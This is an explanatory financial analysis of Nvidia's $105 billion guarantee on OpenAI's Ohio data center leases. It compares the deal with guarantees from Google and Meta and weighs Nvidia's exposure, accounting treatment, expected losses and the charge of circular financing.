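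The gap between the value of the remaining rent and the guaranteed value, which the landlord would absorb like a deductible, could widen later. After ten years, the remaining rent would still be worth about $73 billion, discounted at 7%. If the guaranteed values fell evenly to zero over 20 years, they would by then be $52.5 billion, half their starting level, and the gap would have grown from about $5 billion to about $20 billion. The gap would stay much smaller if the guaranteed values instead fell like the balance of a loan with level payments. Schedule II, which would show how they fall, is unpublished.

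Although The Next Web called a residual value guarantee "a promise about an object, not about a tenant", a data center that earns its owner only rent is worth roughly what tenants will pay for it. If the tenant leaves and rents have fallen, a residual value guarantor and a guarantor of the lease both pay for the same drop in rents.

Even if the totals match, the two guarantees work differently in a small default. If the tenant in the example falls four months behind but is still negotiating with the landlord, a rent guarantor owes $333 million immediately. Under the Ohio terms, the landlord could not claim a covered loss amount until it was ready to end the lease. A landlord with loan payments due next month might prefer the rent guarantee for that reason alone, even with a lower maximum.

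After a large default, lenders might prefer the lump sum because they could apply it to the loan and wouldn't have to depend on the guarantor's finances for another ten years.

### Nvidia's guarantees for AI clouds

Nvidia had guaranteed data center leases before Ohio, though on a much smaller scale. Those guarantees protected the landlords of AI clouds, companies that buy computing systems and rent out time on them. In its quarterly report, Nvidia describes them as land, power and shell guarantees for these partners' "data center lease obligations in the event of their default". It uses the same "land, power and shell" label for Ohio, which makes the two promises sound more alike than they are. For the AI clouds, Nvidia guarantees lease obligations and mentions no minimum value for the buildings.

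If every partner defaulted and the landlords were owed the full $3.5 billion, the partners' $712 million in escrow would reduce Nvidia's loss to about $2.8 billion, before anything else Nvidia might recover. The $3.5 billion maximum is supposed to fall as the partners pay their landlords over five to seven years.

The exposure has barely fallen so far, from $3,530 million in January 2026 to $3,529 million in July. An even decline over six years would have reduced it by nearly $300 million in that time. Perhaps most of the rent payments hadn't started, or new guarantees offset the reductions. Either way, a promise that the exposure will decline offers little reassurance until the rent payments that reduce it begin, and in Ohio those are still years away.

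Nvidia's guarantees outside Ohio have since grown to nearly four times the August figure, making up about $13 billion of the $118 billion maximum that International Business Times reported in November.

### Google and Fluidstack

Google has backed a tenant's lease in a similar way. Fluidstack is a cloud company that leases data centers from former bitcoin miners, who own sites with a lot of power but have weak credit themselves. In August 2025 one of these miners, TeraWulf, announced that Google would back $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations at a site in New York State, to support the project's debt. A few days later Fluidstack leased more space, and Google raised the amount to $3.2 billion. In return Google received warrants that would bring its stake in TeraWulf to about 14%.

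Another miner, Cipher Mining, announced a similar deal that September. Google backed $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's obligations under a ten-year lease in Texas and received warrants for about 5.4% of Cipher.

These promises concern a tenant's lease obligations, so they belong with rent guarantees, but they don't cover the whole rent. TeraWulf put its contracted revenue from the New York leases at $6.7 billion, of which Google backed 48%. Cipher expected about $3 billion, of which Google backed 47%. Nvidia's $105 billion is about 50% of the revenue that SB Energy's backlog implies for the guaranteed capacity. Relative to lease revenue, the three promises are almost the same size, although two are tied to rent and one to value. The most likely reason is that lenders asked for enough support, in whatever form, to cover the debt.

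Guarantees capped at half the rent can divide losses differently. If a rent guarantee covers the first half of whatever goes unpaid, the guarantor pays from the first missed month, and the landlord loses money only if the default lasts for years. Under a residual value guarantee with a low minimum, the landlord loses money before the guarantor does. Phrases like "Google backs $3.2 billion" or "Nvidia guarantees $105 billion" don't show which kind of guarantee the landlord has.

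Google went further in a deal for a Louisiana site that the miner Hut 8 announced in December 2025. Google agreed to back the payments for the full 15-year base term of Fluidstack's lease, which Hut 8 valued at $7 billion. That is much closer to the full rent guarantee in the example.

### Meta's Hyperion campus

The best-known data center deal with a residual value guarantee works differently from the Ohio deal. In October 2025, Meta announced a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl to build its Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns the rest. The partners estimated that the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment would cost about $27 billion to develop.

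Meta rents the whole campus from the joint venture under an initial four-year lease, with options to extend. A lease that short gives lenders little to rely on when the buildings will take decades to pay for, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends the lease or doesn't renew it, and certain other conditions are met, it makes a capped payment based on what the campus is worth at that time.

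Meta is both the tenant and the guarantor. Its guarantee makes a short lease nearly as useful to lenders as a long one, while letting Meta leave if it pays for the lost value. The guarantee doesn't add anyone else's credit, because if Meta couldn't pay the rent, it probably couldn't pay on the guarantee either.

The landlord in Ohio already has a 20-year lease, and Nvidia's guarantee adds the credit of a second, much stronger company. Nvidia pays only after a default, whereas Meta could owe money even after paying all its rent and leaving in an orderly way. Meta's guarantee is therefore closer to the kind common in car leasing.

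| | Nvidia for AI clouds | Google for Fluidstack in New York State | Meta at Hyperion | Nvidia in Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Lease obligations | Lease obligations | Value of the campus | Value of the sites, plus certain bills |
| Size | Up to $3.5 billion | Up to $3.2 billion | Capped, for a campus costing about $27 billion | Up to $105 billion |
| When payment can fall due | Partner defaults | Fluidstack defaults | Meta leaves or doesn't renew | OpenAI defaults and the landlord intends to end the lease |
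| Duration | Declines over five to seven years | Ten-year leases | First 16 years of operation | Up to 20 years per lease |
| Guarantor's link to the tenant | Supplier | Business partner | Same company | Supplier and shareholder |

*Nvidia's AI cloud figures are from July 2026. The Google and Meta terms are those announced in 2025.*

More residual value guarantees may follow. In August, Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with several large capital providers. The agreements are meant to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. The providers would judge and fund the projects themselves, but Nvidia may choose to give "limited residual-value support" for parts of some projects.

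### Why the $105 billion is not on Nvidia's balance sheet as debt

Nvidia had total liabilities of $91.3 billion on July 26, 2026. Adding $105 billion of debt would have more than doubled them. Nvidia legitimately left that amount out, because a loan has to be repaid whatever happens, while Nvidia pays on a guarantee only if somebody else defaults, and then perhaps only part of the maximum.

US accounting rules generally require a guarantor to disclose, in the notes to its accounts, the most it could have to pay, even if it considers payment very unlikely. It cannot discount that figure or subtract what it might recover from collateral or from the company that defaulted. This is why Nvidia doesn't deduct the AI clouds' escrow from the "maximum gross exposure" it reports.

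The other number is the liability on the balance sheet, which is initially based on what the guarantee is worth. If a guarantee has a $10 billion maximum, a 10% chance that the tenant ever defaults, and an average payment of $3 billion after a default, its expected cost is $300 million. Someone taking on that risk would charge somewhat more than $300 million, so Nvidia would record a liability in the hundreds of millions and disclose the $10 billion maximum in a note.

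Nvidia classifies the AI cloud guarantees as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on somebody's ability to pay their debts. A company has to revalue its derivatives every quarter and include the change in its profit or loss. If the chance of default in the example rose from 10% to 30%, the expected cost would rise from $300 million to $900 million, and the guarantor would report a loss of about $600 million even if nobody had missed a payment. The effect has been small so far, with Nvidia describing the guarantees' fair values as "not significant".

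The classification of Nvidia's AI cloud guarantees as derivatives is a little surprising, because a plain promise to cover a debtor's missed payments usually qualifies for an exception from the derivative rules. Nvidia doesn't explain why these guarantees don't qualify. They may require a payment beyond overdue rent, such as a lump sum when a lease ends, which would make them less like ordinary rent guarantees than the description suggests.

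The August report gives the maximum amount and main terms of the Ohio guarantees but not their accounting class. Nvidia signed them three weeks after the quarter ended, so they couldn't have affected that quarter's balance sheet. The November commentary, as International Business Times described it, doesn't make the class clear either.

The accounting classification affects how soon Nvidia's accounts would show signs of trouble. If the Ohio guarantees are derivatives, a decline in OpenAI's credit should affect Nvidia's profits within a quarter. If they are ordinary guarantees, Nvidia would record their initial value as a liability and account for later losses separately. It would have to estimate expected losses from the start if the rules treat the risk as credit risk. For other risks, it would generally wait until a payment is probable and it can estimate the amount, so OpenAI's finances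 could worsen for a year or more before the liability changed much. A promise about a building's value, triggered by a tenant's default, has features of both kinds of risk.

Meta's position is different because it is the tenant. Under the lease accounting rules, a tenant that gives a residual value guarantee adds to its lease liability only the amount it will probably owe under that guarantee. If Meta expects to keep renewing, or expects the campus to hold its value, that amount can be zero, even though the guarantee made lenders comfortable with a four-year lease.

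## Judging how large Nvidia's risk is and what it gets in return

If Nvidia had to pay the full $105 billion at once, its cash, cash equivalents and marketable debt securities would cover only about half. These totaled $56.6 billion on July 26, 2026, according to its August quarterly report. But very few companies have ever earned money as fast as Nvidia does now, so it could find the rest fairly quickly.

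| | Amount | How $105 billion compares |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and marketable debt securities, July 26 | $56.6 billion | 1.9 times as much |
| Shareholders' equity, July 26 | $229 billion | 46% |
| Cash from operations, six months to July 26 | $74.4 billion | About eight and a half months' worth |
| Net income, quarter to October 25 | $65.3 billion | Just under five months' worth |
| Share buybacks and dividends, quarter to October 25 | $28.1 billion | About eleven months' worth |

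*Own arithmetic on Nvidia's figures.*

Nvidia's shareholders' equity, which is its assets minus its liabilities, has probably grown since July. On November 17, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 20% from the quarter before. Adding that quarter's profit to July's equity and subtracting what Nvidia paid out to shareholders gives equity of about $266 billion in late October. The $105 billion guarantee would be 39% of that.

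Nvidia could most easily free up cash by stopping its share buybacks. Its board approved another $150 billion of buybacks in September, and Nvidia could still spend $227 billion under its approvals, more than twice the limit on the Ohio guarantee. It can also borrow up to $25 billion through short-term notes, and had none outstanding in July.

Nvidia's shares in other public companies are a less reliable reserve. They were worth almost $48 billion in July, but Nvidia couldn't yet sell most of them, and many would probably lose value in the kind of slump that would bring down OpenAI. Nvidia also doesn't accumulate much cash. In the first half of its fiscal year, it spent about $88 billion on buybacks, dividends and shares in other companies, which was more than its operations brought in. It issued $25 billion of bonds in June.

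All of these figures describe 2026, and no payment is likely to fall due before 2028. If Nvidia's revenue fell to half its October level, its gross margin slipped from 75% to 70%, and its operating expenses stayed the same, it would still make about $31 billion a quarter before tax. A $60 billion bill for Ohio would take two quarters of that profit, which would hurt Nvidia but not threaten its survival. This rough test leaves out the cost of parts that Nvidia had ordered and could no longer sell, which might well exceed the Ohio bill.

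The big credit rating agencies don't appear to have said publicly how the guarantee affects Nvidia's rating. Agencies often count a guarantee as debt if they think the guarantor will probably have to pay, and S&P's treatment of Oracle suggests they take dependence on OpenAI seriously. Nvidia has much more room for debt than Oracle, since its bonds totaled about $33 billion in July, roughly half of what it earned in the following quarter.

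### What the $118 billion in November covers

Ohio accounts for $105 billion of the $118 billion maximum that International Business Times reported, and the whole increase since August came from elsewhere.

Some of the increase may come from support for a second AI lab. On August 26, in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Colette Kress said Nvidia would provide "selective credit enhancement" for nearly 2 gigawatts of computing for another lab, which she didn't name. At the Ohio rate, guarantees for 2 gigawatts would total about $49 billion. So either Nvidia offered the second lab much less per gigawatt, or it hadn't signed most of that support by late October.

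Nvidia's support for its customers goes beyond the $118 billion. That figure excludes the computing time Nvidia has promised to buy from AI clouds and the leases it expects to pass on to others, which together came to $56 billion in July. It also excludes Nvidia's investments in AI labs, which had reached nearly $50 billion by August.

In November, Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at a much larger $540 billion. The comparable total for August, including the guarantees, comes to about $530 billion, more than half of it for orders of components and manufacturing capacity. Nvidia expects to pay for those orders in the normal course of business but hopes never to pay on the guarantees.

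Kress discussed the guarantees with analysts on November 17 as interim chief executive. Jensen Huang had resigned the week before, according to *Nvidia releases quarterly earnings, suggests future plans after Jensen Huang's resignation* (Revell, 2026).

The conditions Kress described, such as having financing and power in place, probably change little in Ohio, and Kress presented them as clarifying existing terms. But Kress also said Nvidia was "taking a very strong look" at which companies it would help with financing, according to Technopolis News. That scrutiny could affect whether Nvidia uses its option on the second half of the campus, but it can't undo the guarantees already signed.

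### Why the maximum isn't the expected loss

To lose $105 billion, Nvidia would need OpenAI to default on all nine leases around 2030, when the combined guarantees are near their peak, and the buildings would have to be almost worthless. The expected loss also takes into account how likely a default is and how much Nvidia would recover:

$$
\text{expected loss} = \text{chance of default} \times \text{average loss after a default}
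$$

| Assumed case | Chance that OpenAI defaults | Average loss after a default | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other companies want the buildings | 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Some buildings find tenants | 20% | $30 billion | $6 billion |
| Demand for AI collapses | 40% | $70 billion | $28 billion |

*Own arithmetic on assumed figures, before discounting. The loss is what remains after any repayment by OpenAI.*

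Credit ratings give a very rough guide to the chance of default. In S&P's long-run statistics, roughly 15% of companies rated BB, just below investment grade, default within 15 years, and about a quarter of those rated B do. Hardly any company in those statistics resembled OpenAI, so any estimate of OpenAI's default risk is partly a guess.

The loss after a default is just as uncertain. It would probably be largest if a collapse in demand caused the default, and smaller the later the default came.

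An expected loss is an average, and Nvidia would be unlikely to pay anything close to it. In the middle case, Nvidia has an 80% chance of losing nothing and a 20% chance of losing $30 billion. The expected loss of $6 billion is useful for deciding whether the guarantee is worth giving, but whether Nvidia can afford it depends on the $30 billion, or on the $70 billion in the last row.

### What Nvidia gets for taking the risk

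Nvidia's quarterly report says the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions, "in exchange for the guarantees". This right lasts 20 years and seems to continue even if OpenAI earns a good credit rating and the guarantee ends, in which case Nvidia would keep the sales without the guarantee's risk.

All the public estimates of those sales are based on Nvidia's own figures. Kress said in August that its latest generation of systems, Vera Rubin, brings in about $40 billion of revenue per gigawatt, compared with $25 billion for the previous generation and $18 billion for the one before. At that rate, 4.25 gigawatts would bring in about $170 billion, near the middle of the $150 billion to $200 billion range Kress gave for each generation at the site. Those systems would contain about 1.5 million Nvidia processors.

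On the same call, Huang put the total cost of a gigawatt of data center at about $60 billion. If $40 billion of that goes to Nvidia, $20 billion is left for the building, power and other equipment. At that rate, those items would cost $85 billion for the guaranteed half of the campus, which is close to the figure of about $84 billion implied by SB Energy's spending plans.

In August, Nvidia forecast a gross margin of 72% to 73% for its next fiscal year. At that margin, one generation of systems in Ohio would bring in over $120 billion of gross profit, which is more than the guarantee's $105 billion limit. The profit would also arrive early, because OpenAI has to fill the buildings with computers before it can use them, while a default might come ten years later. If all of those sales depended on the guarantee, Nvidia could lose the full $105 billion and still have a net gain.

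Those sales surely don't all depend on the guarantee. Kress said OpenAI's existing and planned commitments represent about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing, and OpenAI would presumably have put some of those systems elsewhere without Ohio. Nvidia also says it can't make enough chips to meet demand, so it can sell other customers any chips that OpenAI doesn't buy. The guarantee therefore pays for itself only through sales that Nvidia would have lost without it.

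Nvidia wouldn't need very many extra sales to cover its expected loss, though. At a 72% gross margin, an expected loss of $6 billion would take about $8 billion in extra sales, or 5% of the sales from one generation of hardware at the site. An expected loss of $28 billion would take about $39 billion, or 23%. Someone who believes the pessimistic case could reasonably call the guarantee a bad bargain, at least if Nvidia sells only one generation there.

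Exclusivity is worth most if OpenAI would otherwise have bought from someone else. On the August call, Bank of America's Vivek Arya pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both designing their own chips, and that OpenAI had just spoken publicly about one called Jalapeño. Huang replied that such chips mostly run finished models for a single service, while Nvidia's systems do every kind of AI work in any cloud, and that the labs would remain customers for a long time. But if Huang were entirely sure of this, Nvidia would have less reason to want 20 years of exclusivity. (The public can't tell whether the "limited exceptions" leave room for some of OpenAI's own chips.)

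An exclusive right also guarantees Nvidia less than a purchase order would. It keeps OpenAI from filling the buildings with other companies' chips, but the public terms don't require OpenAI to buy a new generation every few years. If OpenAI kept each generation for ten years instead of five, Nvidia would sell it half as many.

Nvidia's option to support the rest of the campus could be worth a similar amount. At $40 billion per gigawatt, another 3.8 gigawatts would bring Nvidia about $152 billion of revenue per hardware generation. Nvidia can wait to see how OpenAI and the first buildings are doing before it decides.

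Nvidia mentions no cash fee for the guarantee. The unpublished letter agreement or the redacted passages might include one, but the words "in exchange" suggest that exclusivity is the main thing Nvidia gets in return. An annual fee of 1% on $100 billion would bring in $1 billion a year, which is small compared with the chip sales.

The $1.5 billion that Nvidia invested in SB Energy in August is separate from the guarantee. Nvidia bought shares with that money, so it can lose it even if OpenAI never misses a payment, for example if the gas plants come late. But the guarantee should raise the value of the shares by making SB Energy's leases easier to finance. Even if the shares doubled in value, the $1.5 billion gain would cover only a quarter of the expected loss in the middle case.

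### The charge of circular financing

Constantin reported that critics called the arrangement circular when news of the talks broke in July. They say Nvidia lends its credit so that OpenAI can rent a building, which OpenAI then fills with Nvidia's products. Nvidia reports the sales as demand for AI. But lenders wouldn't have financed the building on OpenAI's credit alone, so part of that demand exists only because Nvidia took a risk that the lenders refused.

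In a well-known precedent from around 2000, telecom equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to young phone companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. Sales grew quickly for a while, but when many of those customers failed, the suppliers lost both the loans and the future orders.

The charge could be true even if everyone involved is honest. A lender's refusal is informative because it means someone with money at stake has judged the borrower too risky. Once Nvidia guarantees a building, the lender has less reason to study OpenAI's finances, and Nvidia has a motive to be optimistic because it earns money on every chip. The early profit on chip sales strengthens that motive, since a manager paid on this year's results would want to sign guarantees whose losses might come in the 2030s.

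The Ohio guarantee is also one of several ways Nvidia supports its buyers. Kress said the AI labs Nvidia expects to support with its balance sheet would account for about a quarter of its business in the next fiscal year. Nvidia expects revenue to grow 75% that year (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). Combined with its forecast for the current quarter, that implies revenue of about $740 billion, including about $185 billion from these labs. If the labs ran out of money, Nvidia could lose a large share of those sales as well as its investments, and would also have to pay on the guarantees.

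Some of the evidence for the charge is weaker than it looks. Tunguz (2026), a venture capital investor, noted that Nvidia's customers were taking 60 days on average to pay, up from 45 a quarter earlier, and owed it $63 billion. Tunguz reads the longer payment terms as a way to fund buyers outside the largest cloud companies. But Nvidia says it gave the longer terms to customers with investment-grade ratings, which would exclude most of the start-ups that critics worry about.

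### Nvidia's reply

Huang gave Nvidia's simplest answer to the charge of circularity in an August post, saying that OpenAI will pay the lease. The contracts support this, since no money passes from Nvidia to OpenAI under the guarantee. The charge fits Nvidia's $30 billion stake in OpenAI better, because OpenAI can spend that cash on Nvidia's chips.

Still, a guarantor takes on much of the risk that a lender would otherwise bear, even if it hands over no money at the start. The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter* quoted Kress as answering the charge with "we're not making loans" and adding that independent capital judges each deal. In the transcript, Kress said this earlier in the call, about a different arrangement in which Nvidia shares revenue with AI clouds. Nvidia isn't lending in Ohio either, but the point about independent judgment carries less weight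 there because lenders will be judging a building that comes with Nvidia's guarantee.

Kress answered the question of circular financing by saying that the labs' technology is proven, their customers are growing fast, and Nvidia's systems can be moved to other users if a lab fails. She called the risk "limited". Like Huang's argument about reusing the buildings, this depends on there being other customers when OpenAI fails.

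The bottleneck argument better explains why a chip company would guarantee buildings. On the August call, Huang said customers can no longer just buy the technology and switch it on, because they have to secure land, power and a building two or three years ahead. He compared Nvidia's help with this to its earlier deals with memory makers, which people had also found strange. On this view, somebody else might have taken the power if Nvidia had waited until OpenAI had an investment-grade rating.

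Nvidia's sales support the claim that demand is real today. Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, reported that Nvidia forecast in August that it would grow 70% in the next fiscal year, when analysts had expected about 44%. The five largest cloud companies, most of which need no help with credit, were on course to spend nearly $800 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. Nvidia has also had to ration its chips, which suggests it isn't short of customers.

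If Nvidia can sell everything it makes to buyers with strong credit, it needs a reason to take a risk on a weaker one. Timing is part of the reason. Nvidia expects chips to stay scarce at least until January 2028, and the first Ohio phase comes after that, when power may be scarcer than chips or Nvidia may have to compete harder for orders. Nvidia probably also doesn't want to depend on a few large cloud companies that design their own chips. Both reasons make commercial sense, but they mean Nvidia is betting on demand several years ahead, and the current shortage is weak evidence of what that demand will be.

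Nvidia's defenders can also point out that the deal shrank after investors objected in July. Technopolis News mentioned reports that Kress had resisted Huang's increasingly ambitious deals and personally cut the guarantee from $250 billion to $105 billion. The article doesn't say where the reports came from, so they deserve some caution. If they are true, they suggest someone at Nvidia was weighing the risk seriously. But most of the reduction came from covering only half the campus, and Nvidia kept the option to cover the rest.

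### Evidence that would favor each side

OpenAI's credit rating would be the clearest early sign of Nvidia's risk. An investment-grade rating from a major agency would support Nvidia's view that OpenAI only lacked a track record, and the Ohio guarantees might then end before Nvidia had paid anything. A rating well below investment grade would support the critics, especially if the agency cited OpenAI's rent and chip commitments.

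Financing for the other half of the campus will help show how much lenders trust OpenAI, because that half has the same landlord, tenant and location but so far no guarantee. If SB Energy can borrow for those buildings on reasonable terms without Nvidia, lenders trust OpenAI, or at least the value of the site. If nobody will lend until Nvidia uses its option, lenders' doubts about OpenAI will have lasted well beyond 2026.

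Nvidia's risk also depends on who finances the chips. OpenAI would pay about $10 billion a year in rent for the guaranteed buildings, based on SB Energy's backlog, but $170 billion of systems replaced every five years would cost it another $34 billion a year. Some of that money may come from the capital providers that signed preliminary agreements with Nvidia in August, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs. If these firms lend based on OpenAI's business, Nvidia's case gets stronger. If they insist that Nvidia also back the chip financing, it could lose money on both the buildings and the hardware, and the $105 billion would understate its exposure in Ohio.

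Nvidia's accounts should show whether it is becoming more dependent on customers it supports. Kress expects a quarter of Nvidia's revenue to come from labs backed by the company's balance sheet. A fall in that share while total sales kept rising would be reassuring. If the share rose to 40% just as chips became easier to get, Nvidia would look much more like Lucent.
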